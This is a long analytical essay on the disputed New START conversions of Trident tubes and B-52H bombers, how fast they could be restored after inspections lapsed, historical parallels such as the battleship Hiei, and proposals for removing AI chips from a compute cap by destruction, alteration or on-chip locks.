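The BCC was the obvious place to deal with the dispute, since it could resolve compliance questions and agree on additional measures to make the treaty more effective. Either government could call a session and put any question on the agenda, and the commission normally met at least twice a year. Its work was confidential, so most public information about the dispute comes from later official statements and from analysts with contacts in both governments.

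According to Podvig, in 2017 the two governments considered a joint statement that they had "agreed to disagree", which would have outlined their differences. He says only that "something didn't work out", and does not say whether they discussed the statement in the BCC.

Such a statement would have put Russia's objection on record without accusing the United States of a breach, which might have kept the issue out of the argument about extending the treaty. It would not have changed any launch tubes or either side's count. The United States had less reason to sign, since it considered its reductions complete and the statement would have drawn attention to a doubt about them. This is a guess about motives, and the statement may have failed for a more ordinary reason.

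Talks continued, and by March 2023 the two governments had reached their understanding on voluntary measures for the submarine tubes. Podvig had suggested roughly this in 2018, when he wrote that the only remedy was to get Russia to agree to the procedure, perhaps after the Americans had modified it slightly.

The BCC could not change either side's substantive rights, so voluntary measures suited it. A decision that removing gas generators was no longer enough would arguably have taken away a right the United States had under the list. An American offer to do or show more than the treaty required did not affect that right.

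### What would have settled the matter

The simplest way to convert the submarine tubes was the first method on the Protocol's list. A ring like the one in START II, fixed so that removing it meant destroying it, could have made each tube too narrow for a Trident. Inspectors could have checked the result with a measuring tape, without having to decide what counts as a critical component. Partly filling each tube with concrete would also have worked, by making it too short. One of Podvig's readers objected that concrete would affect a submarine's buoyancy, and Podvig replied that the Navy did not need to fill the entire tube. Either change would have taken more work than removing a gas generator, and would have made it harder for the Navy to use the tubes again after the treaty ended. That may be why Russia wanted such a change and why the United States would have resisted it.

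The B-52Hs had no equivalent, because the Air Force wanted them to keep carrying large conventional missiles. The United States could instead have followed START II's approach by moving the converted aircraft to a base without nuclear bombers, keeping nuclear weapons far away and barring the crews from nuclear training. Russia could have monitored much of that without having to decide whether a capped cable proved conversion. This would have been less convenient for the Air Force, which wanted to keep both kinds of B-52H together.

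Russia could not demand a visit to the four training silos under the treaty. Even if the United States had accepted Russia's label for them, "silo training launchers", the Protocol exempted such launchers from inspection. Podvig largely agreed with the American definition, but he still thought the United States should show Russia the silos, outside the inspection quota.

It would also have helped to require the owner to stop after the first item until the BCC recorded the procedure or a fixed period ran out. Russia would then have had to state its objection while the United States could still change the design cheaply, and the time limit would have kept Russia from blocking the work indefinitely. As it was, Russian officials say they began raising doubts about the tubes in 2015, and the Navy finished the last ones in 2017 by the same method.

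No procedure could have forced a government to say it was satisfied, but a steel ring in each of the 56 tubes would have given Russia less to complain about. Podvig expected that Russia would always be able to complain if it wanted to. He did not think the military stakes were high, because the United States could add many warheads to its other launchers with or without those tubes.

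## How quickly converted weapons can be restored, and what happens when inspections stop

The United States did not claim that its converted tubes and bombers could never be restored. The case for reversible conversions therefore depends on restoration being slow enough and visible enough for the other side to notice and respond. That depends on the restoration time, meaning how long it takes to return a converted weapon to its capped use, and on whether anyone is still checking. Evidence since 2020 weakens both parts of the argument.

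### The cost of restoring the bombers

In 2024 the armed services committees of both houses of Congress proposed restoring nuclear capability to the conventional-only B-52Hs once New START had expired. The Air Force estimated that this would cost about $4.5 million for roughly 30 aircraft, or about $150,000 each (Albon 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). Brian Knight, a manager in the B-52 program office, would not describe the work, but said "we know how to do it and it's relatively easy".

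Two other people had given opposite opinions that year. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, thought the job could "probably be done without much difficulty", because the wiring was probably still in place and technicians could put back the removed parts. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said it would cost "a great deal of money". *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, published by The War Zone (now TWZ), quotes both.

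The Air Force figure supports Gunzinger on the cost of the aircraft work. The $4.5 million is about one part in 200,000 of the $901 billion that Congress authorized for defense in fiscal 2026. It probably leaves out much, such as nuclear cruise missiles, secure storage and crew training, some of which Smith may have had in mind. Smith also objected that the work would interfere with the B-52's modernization, which is meant to keep it flying into the 2050s. He had a point. Brigadier General Erik Quigley, who oversaw the bomber programs, called the workload manageable but said the Air Force would have to adjust a maintenance schedule that it usually sets two years ahead.

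The committees wanted the work to start within a month of the treaty's limits lifting in 2026, and the Air Force expected to finish by 2029. Three years sounds slow, but it reflects the plan to do the conversions while each bomber was in the depot for other reasons. The price suggests that the work on a single aircraft is much shorter. If the whole $150,000 went on labor at $150 an hour, it would buy 1,000 hours, or two and a half weeks for a crew of ten. An air force in a hurry could presumably restore 30 bombers in months. (The 11 converted B-52Hs that were presumably in storage are a different matter, since the larger job there would be getting them to fly.)

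Russia might have been able to spot a restoration in photographs. According to TWZ, a nuclear-capable B-52H has a prominent antenna on each side of its rear fuselage, so a good photograph shows which bombers the Air Force treats as nuclear. Seeing the antennas would be decent evidence of an open restoration, but not seeing them would be weak evidence against a secret one. The parts listed in Russia's 2018 letter to Congress were a switch, a box, connectors and wires inside the aircraft. An owner could secretly reinstall those and leave the antennas off, provided the bomber could deliver its weapons without them.

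### The cost of reopening the submarine tubes

Much less is publicly known about the tubes. TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*, published the day New START expired, says it is unclear how much effort reactivating them would take.

According to Kristensen's account of the treaty data, the Navy disabled all 56 tubes in about a year. If it kept the gas generators, it could perhaps reopen the tubes at a similar pace. It would probably need somewhat longer, because it would have to test each ejection system before relying on it to launch a missile, and submarines on patrol would have to return first. A year or two for all 14 boats seems a reasonable guess.

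The budget reconciliation act that Congress passed in July 2025 set aside $62 million for converting Ohio-class tubes to accept additional missiles. It barred the Navy from committing the money before March 1, 2026, a little over three weeks after New START was due to expire. If the money covers all 56 tubes, the cost is about $1.1 million per tube, roughly seven times the cost of restoring a B-52H.

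Reopened tubes would also need missiles. Vice Admiral Wolfe, who is in charge of the Navy's strategic missiles, told a House subcommittee that building more of the current Trident was "not practical" because parts were obsolete and the industrial base was weak (*FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, 2026). The Navy does not plan to introduce the next version until 2039, so any missile for a reopened tube would have to come from existing stock. The 239 spare Tridents of March 2019 would have been enough to fill the 56 tubes, but doing so would have used nearly a quarter of them, and the same stock has to supply flight tests and help arm the new Columbia-class submarines.

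Reopening the 56 tubes would also be only a stopgap for those who want more tubes at sea, because each tube will be lost when its submarine retires. The Columbia class, which will replace the Ohio class, will have 16 tubes per boat, and the Navy expects the first boat in 2028. According to Defense One's *More Columbia-class submarines?*, Admiral Richard Correll, the head of U.S. Strategic Command, compared the 280 tubes on today's boats with the 192 on the 12 planned Columbias in March 2026.

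### Adding warheads would do more

Podvig played down the military importance of the dispute because the United States could add warheads to missiles it had already deployed. The rough figures in the table support his view. They show the extra warheads each step would allow, assuming four warheads per Trident and 20 cruise missiles per B-52H.

| Step | Extra warheads | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
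| Reopen and fill 56 Trident tubes | 224 | Shipyard work, and no new missiles of the current type |
| Add one warhead to each of the 209 Tridents in tubes in March 2019 | 209 | Submarines have to return to port |
| Add two warheads to each of 400 Minuteman IIIs | 800 | Some missiles need a different payload section, and warheads may be short |
| Restore 30 B-52Hs | Up to 600 | Supply of nuclear cruise missiles |

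Adding one warhead to each Trident at sea would provide almost as many extra warheads as reopening every disputed tube, without altering any submarines. A Trident can carry up to 14, depending on the type, so there is room. The Minuteman III carried three warheads when the Air Force introduced it in 1970. In *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, Gebara (2026), a lieutenant general responsible for the Air Force's nuclear policy, listed the missile's ability to carry more than one as a strength. TWZ cautions that the time and cost of adding warheads are unclear and that enough suitable warheads may not be available.

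The bomber figure is the least realistic. The only nuclear weapon authorized for the B-52 is the AGM-86B cruise missile, which the Air Force fielded in 1982 with a planned life of ten years. It is now in its 44th year of service, and its successor is still in flight tests. Without more missiles, restoring 30 bombers would mostly spread the existing missiles over more aircraft, which would make them harder to destroy on the ground but would not add warheads.

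Russia could also load more warheads onto the missiles and bombers it already has. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimate in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that this could raise its number of deployed warheads by up to 60 percent. They think Russia could arm its bombers within hours or days and fully load its submarines within months, but that changing the load on every ICBM could take several years.

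The slowness of restoring a converted weapon gave less protection than it might seem, because New START never limited stored warheads, and loading them onto existing missiles was faster. An American government planning a breakout would have loaded more warheads onto its Trident missiles before turning to the sealed launch tubes. This makes Russia's complaint seem less urgent, but it does not resolve it. A state could do both, and extra launchers are useful even to a navy with spare room on its missiles, because a missile with a heavier load cannot fly as far.

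### Six years without inspections

American officials answered Russia's doubts by pointing to inspections. The two governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them.

The Navy had finished converting the last tubes by September 2017, so Russia had about two and a half years to recheck them. Rechecking all 56 would have taken almost six years.

In August 2022, while the two governments were discussing resuming inspections, Russia told Washington that it was withdrawing its sites from inspection under the treaty's provision for temporary exemptions. It argued that sanctions, visa rules and closed airspace kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. Washington denied this. That November, Russia postponed a session of the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission due to open in Cairo, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's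 participation in the treaty.

The exchange of information stopped soon afterwards. In March 2023 a senior Russian diplomat said that Moscow had suspended all of it, including notices of missile tests (Isachenkov 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). Russia said it would still announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States stopped sending Russia most of its own notifications that June. By then neither side was telling the other when a weapon changed status or location, and an openly restored bomber would have returned to the count through such a notice.

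Inspections protect against restoration only if the interval between them is shorter than the time the owner needs to finish the work. An inspector who comes every few months can catch a conversion half undone, or at least find a tube open that should be sealed. Almost six years passed between the last inspections and the treaty's expiry. The Air Force's leisurely schedule for restoring 30 bombers would have fitted into that gap with more than two years to spare, and the work on the tubes probably would have too. There is no sign that the United States restored any of these weapons, but Russia could not have known that, because it had only satellites to rely on, which cannot see inside a B-52 or under a bolted cover.

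Without inspections, the United States had to rely on satellites and other national technical means to judge Russia's compliance, and American assessments differed. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, told senators two days before the treaty expired that national technical means had confirmed that Russia's deployments stayed within the limits after the suspension (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Strategic Competition in an Unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty Environment*, 2026). The State Department had been more cautious in a January 2025 report, quoted by Kristensen and colleagues. It had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone above the limits on a large scale in 2024, but thought Russia might have exceeded 1,550 deployed warheads by a small number for part of the year.

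Satellites can therefore detect a large change in the number of missiles and submarines, but not small changes inside them. Restoring a converted weapon changes almost nothing visible from above.

At the same hearing, Timothy Morrison, a Hudson Institute fellow who had worked in the first Trump White House, borrowed a question from the strategist Fred Iklé, "After detection - What?", and said he feared that the American options were limited. Restoration that takes three years gives a rival time to respond only if the rival has a response it can carry out in that time. Russia would have had one, since it could load more warheads onto its own missiles. According to Morrison, the United States is in a weaker position because it can no longer produce nuclear weapons as fast as it did in the 1950s.

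### What has happened since the treaty expired

New START expired on February 5, 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated" and asked for a new one, and a State Department official rejected the offer. Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi were working on an informal promise to observe the limits for six months, but the White House press secretary said she knew of no such agreement. Russia has indicated that it will stay within the limits for now.

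Pressure to undo the conversions began well before that. In 2023 the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States, a bipartisan panel, advised the government to plan for adding warheads to its ICBMs, reconverting B-52Hs and opening the sealed Trident tubes. *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight* (Liang, 2026) reports that Congress then required annual briefings on how the Pentagon was following this advice. The defense act for fiscal 2026 repeated the requirement and withheld some funds until the briefings began, which suggests they were late.

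In 2024, congressional committees proposed requiring the Air Force to reconvert the bombers, with a set start date. The final act for fiscal 2025, signed that December, allowed the Air Force to reconvert them once New START had ended, but according to TWZ it did not require this and provided no timetable or funds.

The House Armed Services Committee asked for a briefing on "progress" in returning the tubes to use, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Despite the word "progress", the request is poor evidence that work was under way. It only asked for a briefing, and it appeared in the report accompanying a bill; such reports do not have the force of law. The $62 million is stronger evidence.

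Shortly after New START expired, Global Strike Command told TWZ that it had the capability and training to put multiple warheads on the Minuteman III and to "convert its entire B-52 fleet" to carry both nuclear and conventional weapons "if directed by the President". It declined to comment on its force posture. TWZ noted that the government had announced no plans to enlarge the arsenal. In April, Gebara testified that any change to the force should reinforce the existing modernization program and not compete with it, much as Smith had argued.

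By the fall of 2026 the public record stood as follows.

| Weapon | Authorized | Funded | Ordered | Done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 conventional-only B-52Hs | Yes, for fiscal 2025 onward | No dedicated money announced | No order announced | Still conventional-only in early 2026 |
| 56 sealed Trident tubes | Yes, through the 2025 funding | $62 million, usable from March 2026 | No order announced | Still 20 tubes in use per boat |
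| Extra Minuteman III warheads | No treaty bar since February 2026 | No dedicated money announced | No order announced | Still one warhead each in early 2026 |

The entry for the tubes rests on Correll, who was still counting 20 per boat in March, and on Howard (2026), a Navy officer whose October article in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine, *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, described 20 per boat as remaining operational. A year earlier, Wolfe had told senators that the number was 20 "in accordance with the New START Treaty", and the reported number has not changed now that the treaty is no longer in force. However, a state can reopen a tube without announcing it, and the Navy would have some reason to keep quiet.

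The House committee's draft bill for fiscal 2027 would also ask the Pentagon to study recertifying the B-1B for nuclear missions, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems*. Russia never disputed the B-1B's conversion, which had removed the bomber from New START altogether. The Air Force had altered it more than the B-52H, welding metal sleeves into the fittings that would hold pylons for nuclear cruise missiles. The Air Force plans to retire the B-1B in the mid-2030s, so the study may not lead to recertification. Even so, the proposal shows that a state can reconsider a conversion that satisfied everyone at the time.

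All this gives some support to both governments' positions. Russia was right that the bombers were easy to restore, and the price is now public. But the United States has not hurried to restore them so far, as Russia feared it would. The potential disruption to other programs and the lack of an order seem to have held the Air Force back, since the conversions themselves are hardly an obstacle.

### The battleship *Hiei*

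In an older case, Japan did restore a converted weapon. Under the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to give up some capital ships, but the treaty let each keep one disarmed ship for training. Japan kept the *Hiei*, a battlecruiser that had entered service in 1914 with eight 14-inch guns in four turrets.

Under the treaty's annex, the owner could leave no more than three turrets. It had to remove the conning tower and the side armor belt between the first and last turrets, and remove or wreck the torpedo tubes and every boiler beyond those needed for 18 knots. By the end of 1932 the Japanese navy had removed one turret, the armor belt and most of the boilers from the *Hiei*, which made the ship about ten knots slower.

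Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the naval treaty system, whose limits expired at the end of 1936. Work to rebuild the *Hiei* began at about that time and finished in January 1940. The rebuilt ship had its fourth turret and armor back, and new machinery gave it a speed of close to 30 knots. In December 1941 it escorted the carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor.

This conversion was much more drastic than anything done to a B-52H, and the rebuilding took more than three years. Some of that time went into improvements, so restoring only what had been removed would have been quicker. The naval treaties had no inspectors and relied on the difficulty of hiding a battleship. The *Hiei* stayed disarmed while the treaties lasted.

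Britain and the United States altered the *Iron Duke* and the *Wyoming* under the same rules. Neither ship returned to the battle line, but during the Second World War the *Iron Duke* served as a depot ship and the *Wyoming* was used for gunnery training. All three navies had done similar work on similar ships, so the procedure cannot explain why only the Japanese ship returned. Japan wanted a fast battleship to go with its carriers, while Britain and the United States had newer ships or better uses for their shipyards. The alterations delayed a ship's return to service, and that delay began when the treaty ended.

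### Converted chemical weapons plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is stricter about conversion than either START treaty, and its inspections do not lapse as easily. States have to destroy their chemical weapons production plants, but in cases of "compelling need" a state can ask the other members for permission to convert a plant to peaceful use. According to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, states declared 97 plants, destroyed 74 and converted 23, many of them in Russia.

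Article V of the Chemical Weapons Convention has the kind of test that New START lacked. A converted plant must be no more capable of being turned back into a chemical weapons plant than any other peaceful facility that does not handle the most dangerous class of chemicals. The conversion need not be irreversible, a requirement that would make little sense for a chemical plant because a determined state could adapt many ordinary factories. A similar rule for the B-52Hs would have required comparing a converted bomber with one that had never carried nuclear weapons, and the Air Force would have had to account for the wiring it left in place.

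For ten years after the OPCW's director-general certifies that a conversion is complete, the state must give inspectors unimpeded access to the plant at any time and report each year on its activities. Inspectors may look at every area, activity and piece of equipment, and take samples. After that, the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, decides what verification should continue. The treaty sets no end date for verification.

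New START differed from the chemical convention in two ways. Only the rival government had the right to recheck a converted weapon, so the right became useless once the two governments stopped dealing with each other, whereas the OPCW sends its own inspectors on behalf of more than 190 states. The right also ended with the treaty, however recent the conversion, while the chemical convention has no expiry date. A ten-year rule like the convention's would have entitled inspectors to return to the last converted Trident tubes until September 2027, about nineteen months after New START expired.

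## Three ways to take AI chips off a cap: destruction, permanent alteration and locks

A state that had to cut its stock of AI chips would have much the same options as a navy with surplus missile tubes. It could destroy the chips, alter them so that they could no longer do the restricted work, or keep them running under controls that others could check. Each option is harder to verify for chips than for launchers, because chips are small, portable and made by the million.

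### Chips, servers and clusters

An AI chip does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick, can do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a format common in AI development. It keeps the numbers it is working on in high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in the same package. A server is a computer with several chips, often eight, connected by very fast links. A cluster is a group of networked servers that can work on a single job.

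Developers use these chips for training, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, and for inference, in which the finished model answers users' requests. In a large training run, thousands of chips each process a different batch of data and constantly exchange the resulting corrections, called gradients. Inference needs far fewer closely linked chips, from dozens to the low hundreds according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. A cap meant to prevent more powerful models would aim mainly at training, but most AI chips can do both.

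There is no sharp line between AI chips and other processors. Scher and Thiergart follow American export controls, which leave out most chips not meant for data centers, including those in gaming computers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use a broader definition in a later MIRI proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It covers circuits designed primarily for AI, and other hardware may also count if its owner can effectively repurpose it.

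### What a compute cap would count

A cap could count chips, much as START I and New START counted launchers. This is simple, but a new chip can do the work of several old ones, so a state could gain capacity while staying under the cap by replacing old chips with new ones. The parties could instead count computing capacity, as the MIRI draft does by converting every chip into "H100-equivalents" according to its speed.

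The parties could also limit training runs, measured by the total number of operations in each run. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with a threshold of this kind, above which AI development would need rigorous oversight. Chips would then not count toward a limit as weapons do under New START, so a state would never have to take one off the count. But Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors would still have to verify every combination of chips large enough to break the limit.

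The MIRI draft combines these approaches. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, slightly less than was used to train leading models of 2025, and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips with more speed or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24 if they ran at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers.

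Under the draft, each state would keep a register of its covered clusters and update it at least every 90 days. The draft therefore needs a rule for when a chip leaves the register, just as START I needed one for when a silo left the count. The draft does not limit how many chips a state may own, although a council that would start with the United States and China could limit yearly production.

### No agreement caps AI hardware yet

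As of December 2026, no international agreement is known to cap AI chips or the computation that states may use. The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about a cap. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

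In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that this had nothing to do with competition between the two countries, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government has explained how the commitment will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

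The main limits on hardware are American export controls, which China opposes. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened them to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in other countries' data centers. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must now apply for licences to buy the most advanced chips. These rules restrict what China can obtain but do not limit the American stock, so neither side has a count to remove chips from.

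Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad complicate the controls and would also complicate a cap. Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented data centers abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). A treaty would have to settle whether a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents counts toward China's total, Malaysia's or neither.

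Proposals for removing chips therefore come from researchers, and no government has tested them in a negotiation.

### The case for destroying surplus chips

Under Article V of the MIRI draft, broken, defective and surplus chips "continue to be treated as functional chips" until the agreement's technical body has coordinated certification of their destruction. A state may not destroy chips on its own, since it could then claim to have destroyed chips that it had hidden. It also may not salvage or resell the parts without permission. START I had a similar rule, under which even a weapon damaged beyond repair had to go through the full elimination procedure.

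Article V also accepts "rendering permanently inoperable" as an alternative to destruction. New START's conversion rules had no word like "permanently", but the draft does not define it. The draft also leaves the approved methods to an annex still to be written and has no equivalent of START I's eight-meter crater.

A major argument for destruction is that a destroyed chip cannot be used again even if the treaty breaks down, as New START did. The MIRI draft would also require a withdrawing state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either transfer its covered clusters to approved control outside its territory or make them permanently inoperable.

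That rule would be hard to enforce. The proposal acknowledges this and mentions North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. A state that withdrew in order to train a forbidden model would have little reason to give up its remaining chips, though it could not bring back those it had already destroyed.

Destruction also suits chips because they are easy to hide. Satellites could photograph a retired bomber in the desert for 90 days, but a pallet of retired chips fits in a warehouse. Scher and Thiergart expect lost or stolen AI chips to be difficult to find, since they look much like other computers from a distance. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Stored chips draw no power, so someone would have to guard them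 for as long as the agreement lasted.

Old chips, unlike launchers in storage, may also become more useful for forbidden work as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If 16 H100s would need two years to train a particular model today, then after three years of such progress they could train it in about four weeks. The draft would ban the research behind these gains, but the ban might not work completely.

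Destroying surplus chips would often cost little. An AI chip's working life is typically only a few years, so many of the chips a state wanted to remove would be near the end of it. The United States was in a similar position with the B-52s it cut up in the 1990s.

MIRI's researchers do not want to destroy all newer chips. They estimate that if states decommissioned all existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to build the hardware for a forbidden project, which would give others much more time to step in. But states would also lose the use of existing AI models, and the researchers think tracking and monitoring would work well enough to make this loss unnecessary.

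A chip owner can replace a destroyed chip by buying a new one, whereas a state that demolished a silo had to build another in the open. Destruction therefore lowers the total only if the parties also control production, which is presumably why the MIRI draft would monitor chip factories and allow limits on their output.

Undeclared chips are another weakness. The research group Epoch AI, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to known smaller companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. A state could destroy 10,000 chips in front of inspectors and still have more than that at undeclared sites. Monitoring or altering declared chips would not reveal the undeclared ones either.

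### The case for permanent alteration

A state might prefer to alter its chips so that they could no longer help with large training runs but could still run finished models. Ideally, the change would be permanent and inspectors would need to check it only once. This would preserve most of the chips' value and rely less on a good relationship between the parties than the Trident tube and B-52H conversions did, which became a problem when that relationship deteriorated.

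The connection between chips is the most promising thing to alter, because training depends on it heavily. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into "pods" of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and a very slow connection to the outside. A pod could still run a chatbot, because that involves sending and receiving little data, but it could not take part efficiently in a training run across many pods, because the gradients would arrive too slowly.

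They think data centers could do this within a year using modified networking equipment. Inspectors would not need to read anyone's code. The limits might also prevent permitted work that moves more data, such as generating video. Researchers are also developing training methods that need less communication. The MIRI draft would let its technical body impose similar limits, along with limits on speed and numerical precision.

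Pod size also matters. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the 10^24-operation threshold for prohibited runs, so a pod of 128 would need about three months. Because no gradients would have to leave the pod, bandwidth limits of this kind would stop very large training runs but not every run that the draft prohibits. With pods of 16, a run of 10^24 operations would take two years, but some large models might not run efficiently on so few chips.

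Slow network equipment is also not a permanent alteration, because an owner could replace it and restore the connection. Scher and Thiergart therefore pair the limit with cameras and inspections. Disabling the links on the chip or circuit board itself would be more durable. They note that other researchers have discussed building such limits into new chips, but this would not help with chips already in use.

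Removing memory would probably be harder to undo, because leading AI chips have the memory built into the package. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier AI chips use, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A state that wanted to restore thousands of stripped chips would need access to one of the few supply chains that would be closely monitored under a treaty.

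But inference needs memory too. Scher and Thiergart explain that a chip's speed at reading memory tends to limit text generation more than its calculation speed does. Removing memory could therefore ruin a chip for the work that the treaty meant to permit. It also would not remove the chip from the MIRI draft's controls, because the draft covers any group of chips that exceeds 16 H100s in either calculation speed or memory. Twenty H100s with half their memory removed would have less memory than 16 ordinary ones but would still exceed the limit on calculation speed.

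From late 2023, after the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card to China, press reports described small Chinese workshops moving the card's processor and memory onto new circuit boards with coolers suited to AI servers. Reports in 2025 described versions with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount. The workshops were adding memory that the manufacturer had left out, and a state restoring stripped chips would have far more resources than they did.

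The parallel is imperfect because a gaming card has separate memory chips soldered around the processor, which are much easier to replace than the memory inside an AI chip's package. The reports are better evidence about what a cap should cover. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis, and Scher and Thiergart mostly do too. If a treaty did the same, a state could remove AI chips from the count and replace some of the lost capacity with rebuilt gaming cards that were never counted.

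Another option is to replace general AI chips with ones designed only for inference. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to four years. They caution that owners could probably adapt some of today's inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training fairly easily. An agreement would need chips deliberately designed to be bad at training, and the state would still have to deal with the old ones.

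The MIRI draft has no procedure for removing a converted chip from the register. It does end monitoring of a chip plant if a state closes the plant or repurposes it under satisfactory oversight. A plant can't be moved to a warehouse, and inspectors could see whether its specialized machines had been removed. But an altered chip may look the same as a working one from outside, much as a converted B-52H resembles a nuclear one.

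### The case for keeping chips in use under locks

An on-chip lock is a control in the chip's hardware or firmware (its built-in software). It leaves the chip able to train a large model but stops it from doing so without permission. The nearest parallel in New START is the bolted submarine tube. Many researchers who write about AI agreements favor a mix of locks and monitoring over destruction. The table shows how Koopmanschap and Barten classify four of the eight proposals they compare.

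| Proposal | On-site inspectors | Limits on links between chips | Kill switches | Offline licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (the MIRI draft) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scher and Thiergart | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harack and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |

Their comparison has no category for destroying surplus chips, even though the MIRI draft has a rule for this. This suggests that the field has thought much more about controlling chips than about getting rid of them.

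The last two proposals in the table are broad surveys of verification. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues examine five families of possible agreements. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where several of them work, stresses that a state has to show it is following the rules without revealing its most important secrets. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues look at how to combine methods so that each covers the others' weak points. Koopmanschap and Barten classify this plan as one that relies on inspectors, cameras, sensors and checks of declared work, and does not limit what the chips can do.

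The most ambitious kind of lock is the "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or flexHEG. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part study of the idea, which begins with *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). In the version that Scher and Thiergart consider most practical in the near term, engineers would put a small secure processor next to the AI chip and seal both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record what the chip does, or encrypt the chip's traffic so that it could communicate only with approved chips.

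A lock could also enforce a licence. An international regulator would authorize each chip for a set period or amount of computation and renew the authorization if the chip's owner was following the rules. The parties could update the rules without replacing the chips, and if the security were good enough, they would not need to know where each chip was. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers features built into new chips and modifications to existing ones.

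Expiring licences, unlike New START's inspections, would still restrain the parties after they stopped cooperating. If two states had to renew each other's chip licences and one refused, the other's chips would become unusable when the licences ran out. Scher and colleagues mention such a scheme as a way to discourage withdrawal, along with "mutual killswitches" that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, but they left both out of the draft itself. Governments might well hesitate to give a rival that much power over their economies.

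Locks also have a political advantage over destruction, because owners could keep earning money from their chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that reliable checks on what chips are doing would make states more willing to join an agreement, since permitted work could continue. The parties can also lift the locks if they later decide the restriction is unnecessary.

The main objection to locks is that the owner has the chip, so a state could spend years and billions of dollars breaking the lock in a laboratory. Each side would also need to be sure that the other had not built a secret way around the lock. Scher and Thiergart think that current chips are probably not secure against the most capable governments. They estimate that a sealed enclosure for existing chips would take one to two years to develop, plus another year to produce and install. A 2024 study estimated that good mechanisms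 of this kind would take two to five years, and in November 2025 Scher and colleagues were not aware of significant progress since that study.

Nvidia tried a much simpler lock in 2021. In February it announced that its new RTX 3060 gaming card would mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half speed, to leave more cards for gamers, and it later extended the limit to other models. In March Nvidia accidentally removed the limit from the RTX 3060 in a test version of its own software. In May 2022 NiceHash, a company that serves miners, released software that it said restored full speed on most of the limited cards.

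The limit thus lasted about 15 months against people seeking to profit from mining. Nvidia had not designed it to withstand a government, and no inspectors were checking the cards, so its failure does not show that a sealed enclosure would fail. The limit also only doubled the time that mining took, whereas Scher and Thiergart argue that safeguards should make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

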